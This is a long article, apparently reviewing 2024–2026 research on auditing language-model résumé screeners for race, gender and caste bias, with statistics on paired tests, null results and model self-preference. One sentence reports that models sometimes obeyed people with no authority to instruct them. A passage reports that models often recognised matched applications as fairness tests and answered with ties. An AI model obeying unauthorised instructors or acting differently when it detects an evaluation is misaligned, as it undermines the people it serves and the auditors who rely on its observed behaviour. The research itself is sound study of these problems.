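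Two of the groups later tested more models. An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models gave women higher scores. The article says in one place that "most" models gave Black men lower scores and in another that the pattern was consistent across all five. Gaebler and colleagues went from eight models to eleven, and women and minorities still scored slightly higher, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*.

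*FAIRE* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found some racial gap in each. The gaps were clearest on subjective criteria such as cultural fit. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the original résumé scored higher on average than the versions altered to signal any race, including white. An audit that compares only Black and white names would not detect this difference.

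### Fourteen models and one prompt

By 2026, researchers had evidence of bias in several directions, but their experiments differed in almost every respect. Gao and colleagues kept the experiment the same and changed only the model. They used only entry-level postings, which they identified by words in the title such as "analyst" or "assistant", and built four pairs of candidates for each posting. This produced 24,024 pairs for race, and crossing race with gender produced 48,048 pairs for gender.

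The researchers gave every model the same prompt and required a one-word answer. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. For the GPT-5 family, they also turned off reasoning, the step-by-step work that newer models do before they answer.

In the results below, positive gaps favour white or male names and negative gaps favour Black or female names. "Null" marks a gap indistinguishable from zero.

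| Model | Released | Share advanced | Race gap, points | Pairs where only the white / only the Black name advanced | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 (doubtful) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35, null | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
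| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16, null | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03, null |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16, null | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not reported |
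| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14, null | 871 / 904 | +0.11, null |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names, and its gap was about the size of the human one. Of the other thirteen, nine favoured Black names. Testing fourteen models makes a false positive more likely, so Gao and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold, using a Bonferroni correction. The gaps for Gemini and Grok did not meet it, which leaves seven models that favoured Black names and six with no clear racial gap.

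In the race test, the share of candidates advanced ranged from 13% to 91% across models, which makes the gaps hard to compare. Some of that spread may come from the set-up. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the candidates came from the same process. GPT-4o-mini advanced 48% in the race test and 57% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues don't explain either difference. If some setting differed between the two runs, GPT-oss-120b's null result on race may come from a configuration that nobody would use.

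### McNemar's test on the GPT-3.5 results

The fifth column of the table contains everything needed to calculate the racial gap. Each pair of candidates can end in one of four ways. Call the number of pairs in which both candidates advance *a*, those in which only the white name advances *b*, those in which only the Black name advances *c*, and those in which neither advances *d*. With *n* pairs in total, white names advance at a rate of (a + b) / n and Black names at a rate of (a + c) / n. Subtracting one from the other removes *a*:

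gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212

All the evidence of bias comes from the 1,396 discordant pairs, which got two different answers. The other pairs, about 94% of the total, got the same answer twice and affect the 2.12-point gap only by being counted in *n*.

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs are too lopsided to be chance. If race made no difference, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and GPT-3.5 would have favoured each group about 698 times. The test statistic is

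χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so a value of 185.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting supplied four pairs. If GPT-3.5 was unusually biased on one posting, all four could show the same bias and make the evidence look stronger than it was. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The 95% interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, nearly the same as the simple formula gives.

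The gap between white and Black names is statistically significant but small when measured by selection rates. An overall rate of 91% and a gap of 2.12 points imply that GPT-3.5 advanced about 92.1% of white names and 89.9% of Black names. The impact ratio is 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. The gap looks worse when measured by rejection rates, which were about 10.1% for Black names and 7.9% for white names, or roughly a quarter higher for Black names. Both measures are correct, but a vendor would cite selection rates and a plaintiff would cite rejection rates.

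For GPT-5.4-mini the same calculation gives (33 − 1)² / 1,775 ≈ 0.58, which is no evidence of a racial gap. The interval for the gap runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of white names, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a gap close to GPT-3.5's under this prompt.

But GPT-5.4-mini's answer changed with the name more often than GPT-3.5's did. Its discordant pairs made up 7.4% of the total, against 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and the changes happened to balance out between Black and white names. Some of these changes may be noise, because hosted models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Others may reflect a preference for individual names, which could lead to an applicant's rejection even when the racial gap is zero. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how models choose between options, Claude 3 Haiku picked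 "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons.

### Did the bias reverse between generations?

Gao and colleagues describe their finding as a reversal across model generations. The evidence for the later generation is fairly solid, because none of the thirteen models given the same test, from eight developers, significantly favoured white names. The evidence for the earlier generation comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and one model can't show what its generation was like.

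The GPT-3.5-turbo that Gao and colleagues tested may not belong to the earlier generation either. Their paper dates it to May 2023, which matches the listing on OpenRouter, one of the three services they used to reach their models. But OpenAI has pointed the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" at several versions. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the company announced that it would automatically move customers using that name from a June 2023 version to a new one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Its *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page shows the name still pointing there. OpenAI shut down the March and June 2023 versions in September 2024, according to a list that a user compiled in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum.

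Gao and colleagues date their GPT-3.5 model to 2023, but it was probably the version that OpenAI introduced around the start of February 2024, unless they ran it long before the other models they tested. That version would be about a month older than Claude 3 Haiku, which showed no significant racial gap and favoured women by 5.8 points. The claim that every model released in 2024 or later is neutral or has the reverse bias would then be false, because GPT-3.5 would be an exception.

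The paper gives the wrong date for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 but may be right to group it with the 2023 models. The model's training text ends in September 2021, and OpenAI described the update mainly as better formatting and a bug fix, so it may behave much like its 2023 predecessors.

Earlier experiments on GPT-3.5 disagree about the direction of bias. In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and found that it rated women and minorities higher. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and penalised Black men, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men and white names. Results can differ even when audits test the same version. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, a study of ChatGPT's advice, describes two earlier résumé audits of the June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

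Other models from 2023 are also evidence against a reversal. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude 2 and Claude Instant, and women scored higher than men across the group. If models already favoured women in 2023, the change in gender bias that Gao and colleagues describe can't have begun with the 2024 models.

Release dates can't explain why the models in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment favoured white names while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names. Of the three embedding models they tested, E5-mistral dates from the end of 2023, and GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral date from early 2024. All three are about as old as Claude 3 Haiku and only a few months older than GPT-4o-mini.

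Gao and colleagues also suggest that models are now moving towards neutrality, because OpenAI's models went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. Their table gives little support for this outside OpenAI. Three of the four models from 2026 favoured Black names, and GLM-5.1, the newest, had the second-largest gap in that direction. Even for OpenAI, the intervals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini overlap. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five OpenAI models on a different task, inventing fictional people. Bias on most measures fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

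The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that recent chat models, when asked for a quick yes or no about entry-level candidates, are mostly neutral or mildly favour Black and female names. Even a mild preference is a problem for an employer, because disparate treatment is illegal whichever group it favours.

### Model type, prompt or training

The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. In an embedding model, a rare name can shift a résumé's similarity score without anything like a judgement of the candidate. A chat model produces an answer, and its developer has trained it on which answers are acceptable. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, all derived from Mistral 7B, favoured white names in the main test. As a rough comparison, Gaebler and colleagues tested a chat version of Mistral 7B and found only small differences. But the two experiments used different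 names, and changing the names was enough to reverse Wilson and Caliskan's result. Separating the effect of model type from the effect of names would require testing both kinds of model on the same résumés and names.

GPT-3.5's results differed between studies, most likely because the researchers posed the question differently. Model type can't explain a difference within the same model. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary and a rating from 1 to 5, while Gao and colleagues asked for one word. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, the direction of bias stayed the same when they dropped the summary or left out the interview, so neither feature alone explains the difference. Nobody tested replacing the rating with a yes or no.

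That change could matter because the two experiments drew the cut-off at different points. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so their gap concerns who fell in the bottom 9%. An and colleagues used a cut-off of 80, so theirs concerns who reached the top 35%. If a model's scores are more spread out for one group than for another, that group will have more people at both the top and the bottom. The two tests will then find bias in opposite directions, even though neither is wrong.

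Gao and colleagues' prompt also lacked a list of requirements. It gave only the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the candidate's profile. A recruiter who doesn't know what the job needs can do little more than judge whether the person seems suitable, and a name may influence that sort of judgement more. Vendors' products normally include requirements, and may let the model reason before it answers. An and colleagues added full job adverts to their prompt as a check, and their results held, but they were using scores.

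The choice of jobs also limits the findings. Like Gao and colleagues, An and colleagues studied entry-level work, and they warn that their results may not extend to management or highly skilled jobs, where candidates' backgrounds vary more.

The case for training as a cause is stronger. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Gaebler and colleagues suggested in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, that the preference for women and minorities came from post-training meant to correct bias, though they had no direct evidence.

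*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) compares versions of the same models before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. The earlier versions showed small demographic effects, and the tuned versions showed much larger ones. Overall, the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The pattern appeared in every model family, from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Because each comparison keeps the underlying model the same, it is much better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.4-mini, which differ in many ways.

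This result also weakens Gao and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-3.5 reproduced a white advantage present in its original training text, and that later post-training reversed it. If ordinary text taught models to favour white applicants, models trained only on such text should show that bias clearly, but here they showed little bias of any kind. GPT-3.5 had been through post-training too, so the explanation holds only if its post-training worked differently from that of later models. That is possible, but no one outside OpenAI can check.

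A researcher could have resolved the disagreement over GPT-3.5 by running both prompts on the same résumés with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. At OpenAI's price of $0.50 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage), 48,048 prompts of 500 tokens each would have cost about $12. But OpenAI set that version's shutdown date as October 23, 2026, four months after Gao and colleagues' paper appeared, and ordinary customers can no longer run the comparison.

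### How long an audit result stays valid

The delays between release and publication were as follows. Where someone else tested the same version earlier, the true audit delay is shorter.

| Study | Published | Models' release dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, first version | March 2024 | GPT-3.5, from March 2023 | Up to a year |
| Gaebler and colleagues | April 2024 | Eight models, the newest from March 2024 | About 1 month for the newest, 2 for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 |
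| Wilson and Caliskan | July 2024 | End of 2023 to early 2024 | 5 to 7 months |
| An and colleagues, four added models | March 2025 | April to June 2024 | 9 to 11 months |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-3.5 to April 2026 | 2 months to 3 years, median 10 months |

Gaebler and colleagues show that the delay can be short. They published their result about two months after gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 came out, two and a half years before its retirement. Gao and colleagues published a result for what was probably the same version four months before its retirement. All of these studies tested bare models, so the delay is longer for the products that employers bought, and for many of them it has not ended.

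A published result about a model applies only while that model is in use. In January 2024, OpenAI gave customers who used the general model name two weeks' notice before switching them to a new version. Microsoft's *model retirements* describes a similar arrangement on its cloud service, where customers who had chosen automatic updates would move from older versions of GPT-3.5 to version 0125. A vendor could have read a reassuring bias audit of the June 2023 version and, without changing any code, been running a different model by the end of February 2024.

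Vendors that ask for a specific version avoid this until the developer retires that version. OpenAI's list of retirements gives January 14, 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o-mini and recommends gpt-6-luna as its replacement. By then, Gao and colleagues' finding about GPT-4o-mini will have been useful to vendors for about seven months, and their paper does not cover the replacement. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o-mini. An outcome audit that needs eight months of applicants would take longer than either notice period.

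An audit's results may not hold even if the model's name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran three rounds of a fairness audit over 13 months, sending 248,400 requests to models screening start-ups for investment. One model, called by the same identifier a year later, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The provider may have pointed the identifier at a new version or changed how it ran the old one. Customers usually can't tell which, so Facchini recommends that every response include a record of the version that produced it.

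Facchini also found that the successors of retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but in a significantly different size and form. Old audits therefore still have some value, because they show auditors which preference to look for in a replacement model, although its size should be measured again. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias changed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but this may not contradict Facchini's finding, because choosing start-ups is a different task from choosing employees and the direction of GPT-3.5's bias is in doubt.

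The experiments on GPT-3.5 suggest that an audit result can be wrong for an employer on the day it is published, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a vendor's screener asked gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 for yes-or-no answers. Gaebler and colleagues published their audit of that exact version only two months after its release. From the audit, the vendor would have concluded that the model slightly favoured minorities and looked for a penalty against white applicants. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a yes-or-no prompt could instead have penalised Black applicants.

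## When an audit finds no bias: testing the test

Six of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested showed no clear racial gap. A vendor could present such a result as proof that its screener is fair, but an audit can also find nothing because it used too few résumés, because the model gave almost everyone the same answer, or because the bias affects something the auditor didn't measure, such as the summary that a recruiter reads. Several papers from 2026 help tell these explanations apart, mostly by checking whether their own tests could have found a bias.

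### Yes-or-no answers that barely move

An audit can find no bias because its test is so easy that every applicant passes. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés with the identifying fields removed, most models shortlisted every candidate. When that happens, both groups have a selection rate of 100% and the callback gap is zero, even if names might have affected a harder decision.

Roy and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ordinary yes-or-no screening. For each of 14 jobs in India, they generated a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of these qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, making 15 versions per job and 210 in all. Because they had made the changes, they knew which version was stronger. Human experts who judged some of the pairs agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time. Four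 models then judged every résumé 20 times.

The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model's judgement fell after the résumé lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

When only one or two qualifications were missing, Nemotron's share of yes answers did not fall for any job. A name should matter much less than a missing qualification, so a yes-or-no name test on Nemotron would probably find no bias even if the model were biased. MiniMax gave one software engineer an average score of 72.0 with all the required qualifications and 59.5 with three missing, but shortlisted both versions every time.

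Checklists were not a safe substitute. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek.

Roy and colleagues ran their name tests using scores, the most responsive of these interfaces. In the Indian test, they compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no statistically significant link between surname type and a candidate's score or chance of being shortlisted.

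Some individual scores still differed a lot. GPT-OSS scored the same IT résumé, with two qualifications missing, at 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers had classed Nadar as a protected surname. The cut-off that best matched GPT-OSS's yes-or-no answers was 73, so only Duraisamy would have passed. In another case, Nemotron gave the candidate with the protected surname 23 points more. These examples are weak evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results and a large set of scores will always contain a few big gaps.

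The result for US names is harder to dismiss. Roy and colleagues used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, and compared every pairing of the ten ethnic and gender groups. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. On one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 85 for South Asian women's names and 78 for Hispanic men's. The paper's summary, which reports little or no bias in any model, therefore understates the differences in Nemotron's scores. This is the same model whose yes-or-no answers barely changed when qualifications were missing.

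In separate tests, the researchers found that models sometimes obeyed people who had no authority to instruct them, and that explicit permission rules reduced this by varying amounts.

### When the model compares candidates

Asking a model to choose between candidates prevents everyone from passing, but the order of the résumés can affect its choice. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time. In a list of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

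*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite effect, with candidates listed first gaining about 0.11 places in a ranking of four. An auditor therefore can't correct for order with a fixed rule and has to show each group equally often in every position.

An uncorrected order effect can hide gender bias as easily as it can produce the appearance of it. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the second of two equally qualified candidates 60% of the time. If the auditor always lists the man first, women win by 20 percentage points. If the model also has a bias of the same size against women, the two effects cancel out and the audit finds no bias.

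Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They used 12 profiles for each type of decision, put 40 names on each profile, and asked the models for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking. They settled on their main test before collecting data.

When the researchers showed the models the same application under four names, one for each race, the models ranked all four equally every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so the ties between names are not evidence about race in particular.

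When asked to explain a request's purpose in their own words, the models described 89% of these matched sets as tests of fairness or bias. Identical text and an obvious test always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the ties.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also ran a disguised version. Each set contained four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models never declared a tie in these sets and described only 2% of them as fairness tests. But when the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so the multiple-choice question greatly overstated how much they had noticed.

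Without prompting, none of the models' responses identified an application shown on its own as a fairness test. Paired-résumé audits that show one résumé at a time, like Gao and colleagues', are therefore less likely to be recognized as tests than side-by-side comparisons.

The paper's title goes beyond the evidence in suggesting that the design of an audit matters more than bias. The first-place advantage was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the difference was not statistically significant.

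### Positive controls

A positive control is a case with a known effect, which the auditor includes to check that the test can detect one. Suppose an auditor swaps the names on 1,000 pairs of résumés for the claims analyst job and finds no callback gap. She then deletes the claims experience from one résumé in each pair and runs the screener again. If those résumés pass just as often, the screener isn't responding to the contents of a résumé, and the name test's result isn't evidence that the screener is unbiased.

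*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an audit of three models that included this kind of control. The control confirmed that the models recognised real differences in candidate quality. The researchers then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, using a more casual prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias stayed very small throughout, which is better evidence than a single null result under ideal conditions. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, mostly because of how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

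Removing years of experience from a résumé is a much bigger change than replacing the name, so a control based on qualifications doesn't show whether the test could detect a small bias. To check that, the auditor can add a bias of known size to the results and see whether the analysis finds it.

Suppose the screener gives different answers on 10% of the 1,000 pairs. The margin of error on the callback gap is then

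1.96 × √(0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. If the auditor plants a 2-point gap in many samples of this size, she will detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance she needs about 2,000 pairs.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of four sizes in their rankings of patients. They estimated the 0.50 gap at 0.48 and the 0.25 gap at 0.19. Their estimates for the 0.10 and 0.05 gaps were roughly right but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The bias they were looking for was about that small, so these controls alone could not show that the null result was reliable.

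The researchers' best evidence comes from an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every gap larger than a chosen margin. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data rule out a gap of zero. The researchers set the margin at 0.067 places in the ranking, the largest ranking gap in an earlier study of charitable aid.

An audit using 150 disguised sets of job applications estimated a gap close to zero but could rule out only gaps above 0.174 places. Adding 600 sets lowered that limit to 0.052. Both results were null, but only the second was evidence against a bias of the size found in the earlier study. The researchers decided to add the sets after seeing the first result, which is a weakness, though they disclosed it and set the margin before running the equivalence test.

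The same measurement problem affected loans and medical triage. In the table, positive gaps favour Black names over white ones.

| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in ratings from 1 to 5 | +0.047 | +0.045 | +0.003 |
| 95% interval | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.016 to 0.074 | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Smallest ranking gap the test could reliably detect, in places | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.232 |

For triage, the ratings are good evidence that any bias is tiny, but the ranking test could have missed a gap three times the chosen margin. Its null result would therefore give little assurance to a hospital that used a model to rank patients, even though the test used the same models and patients as the ratings.

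None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. If each had been tested alone, the lending gap would have been significant and the hiring gap barely significant. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their ratings fit a small, consistent advantage for Black names, which seems a fairer summary than "no bias".

The researchers also nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the hiring prompt, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points because the method of assigning names had put more of them on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the gap to 0.01. If the mistake had put more Black names on stronger applications instead, it could have hidden a real penalty.

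### Bias in summaries and salary estimates

Even a sensitive test of scores can miss bias in the text a recruiter reads. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés. They used names associated with men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. In each summary, three sentences gave facts from the résumé and a fourth assessed the candidate's fit for the job.

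The factual sentences changed little with the name. The assessments were also similar on average, but a few differed sharply, especially in the three open-weight models. In Llama's assessments for one chief executive job, a candidate with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", while the same candidate with a Black man's name had past experience of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability".

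To see whether such wording affects decisions, Nghiem and colleagues asked two models to rate each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They then counted how often a change of name would change the outcome. If *k* of a candidate's eight versions reach the cut-off, the share of name pairs with different outcomes is

k(8 − k) / 28

where 28 is the number of possible pairs. If six versions pass and two fail, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. The average flip rates at a cut-off of 6 were:

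| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini read only the assessment sentence, scores did not differ significantly between groups. An audit of group averages would have found no bias, even though the sentence made individual results less stable. Recruiters normally see the full summary, which produced flips about as often as the résumé did. But among the candidates whose assessments varied most, the full summary led to gaps of at least two points twice as often as the résumé. The judges were models, and recruiters may respond differently.

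The name was probably not the main cause of the unstable wording. The researchers ran every prompt twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the assessment changed unusually much with a new name, it also changed unusually much when the name stayed the same. An employer could find many of these résumés by running each one twice, without knowing anyone's race.

The same check would show how many of GPT-5.4-mini's changed answers in Gao and colleagues' test had anything to do with the name.

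A model can also treat men and women alike on one question and differently on another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés, with twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. For each version, every model estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.

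Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists differed much less. The first suggestion was a management job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. Men's and women's lists shared few exact titles, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini they overlapped about as much as two lists from the same prompt. An audit that looked only at job suggestions might have reported almost no bias.

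The salary gap reflects wording as well as names, because the women's résumés used words such as "empathetic" and the men's used words such as "decisive". Keita and colleagues separated the two effects on 300 résumés, using every model except GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of four models. For the senior expert, only one model showed a clear effect. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. The recommendations described women in warmer terms, but mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés.

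Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in older models. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women lower pay.

Null results also depend on whether the model detects the cue to a candidate's group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a profile. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American ones. If an audit with these profiles found no bias against Native Americans, it could be because the models often hadn't recognised the profiles as Native American.

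The setting described in a prompt can also change an audit's result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), researchers added realistic details about the employer to prompts that had shown no bias, and gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. *Minimal But Conditional* found no such jump, so added context doesn't always produce bias.

### An even-handed screener can still choose badly

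A coin toss is an unbiased but useless way to screen job applicants. It would pass both a paired-résumé audit and an outcome audit, because its result doesn't depend on names and it advances every group at about the same rate.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested validity and fairness separately. They built pairs of résumés from 186 real job descriptions. In some pairs, one candidate was clearly better, with all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. A model's criterion validity is the share of these pairs in which it picks the better candidate. In other pairs, the candidates were equally qualified but differed in signs of race or gender. The model's discriminant validity is the share of these pairs in which it declines to choose.

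In the table, the first two columns average over all jobs and the last covers software engineering.

| Model | Picks the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picks the better candidate, three apart | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |

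Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column, but when one candidate had one extra qualification, it picked that candidate less than half the time. About 94% of its mistakes were refusals to choose, so it did well on equal candidates partly because it often called unequal ones equal too. It was also one of the six models with no clear racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test. They asked for a yes or no on each candidate, so the two results are not directly comparable, but an employer who saw only the null result would not have learned about this weakness.

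A model's refusal to choose does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but more if the software breaks ties by upload time or rejects everyone without a clear win. About two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were worse, because it chose the weaker candidate.

Models that judged candidates well weren't necessarily fair either. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, Claude Sonnet 4 picked some groups more often than others, while GPT-5 picked groups at nearly equal rates. Across the models, white men were chosen least often.

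These figures are probably optimistic. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points. The test also measures only whether a model detects listed qualifications, not whether the people it selects do the job well.

### What a null result has to report

A null result counts as evidence only if the audit tested the system that applicants face. The auditor needs to name the model version and use the vendor's prompt, interface and cut-off. She should also report how many candidates passed and how far that number fell when she removed a required qualification. If the model compares candidates, each group has to appear equally often in every place in the order.

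Before running the test, she also has to choose the largest gap she would treat as negligible. Statistics can't settle this choice. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin from a study of charitable aid, which has no bearing on how much bias an employer should accept. If 50,000 women a year apply to a company, a gap of one percentage point keeps 500 of them off the shortlist. If the model's two answers differ in 10% of pairs, she needs about 15,400 pairs to measure the gap to within half a percentage point.

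Running each résumé twice under the same name shows how much of the variation is noise. If 10% of answers change when the name changes and 9% change when it stays the same, the name has little effect. If only 2% change when the name stays the same, the name affects some people's results, even if the callback gap is zero.

For the claims analyst job, a useful null result might read: "We tested the live screener on 16,000 matched pairs. It passed 58% of candidates, and 21% after we removed their claims experience. The pass rate was 0.1 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points in women's favour to 0.6 in men's. We had set a one-point limit on the gap in advance, and the test detected a planted gap of that size. Answers changed on 10% of pairs when we changed the name and on 9% when we kept it the same." The vendor would still need a separate test of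 the summaries that recruiters read, and a new test of the screener for its next model.

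## Harms that race and gender audits were not looking for

A paired-résumé audit can detect only the effect of the cue that the auditor changes. If she changes only the name, both résumés in a pair have the same writing style and graduation year, so the audit can't show how the screener responds to differences in style or graduation year. She also tests one screener at a time, which can't show whether other employers reject the same people. And her audit doesn't cover the chatbot that an applicant asks about pay before the interview. Researchers have found problems in all of these areas, usually months or years after the tools came into use.

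### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each of nine models read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of similar length. The same model then compared its own summary with the human one, presented in random order, and picked the stronger.

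Eight of the nine models picked their own summary more often, by 26 to 98 percentage points. Some of that could be deserved, because a chatbot may simply write better. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the preference again with statistical controls for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the estimated effect of the model having written the summary itself, then

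bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

A model's bias toward its own writing is the chance that it picks its own summary over an otherwise similar human one, minus the chance that it picks the human one. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100. The five largest models ranged from 67% to 82%. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28%, and the smallest model had none.

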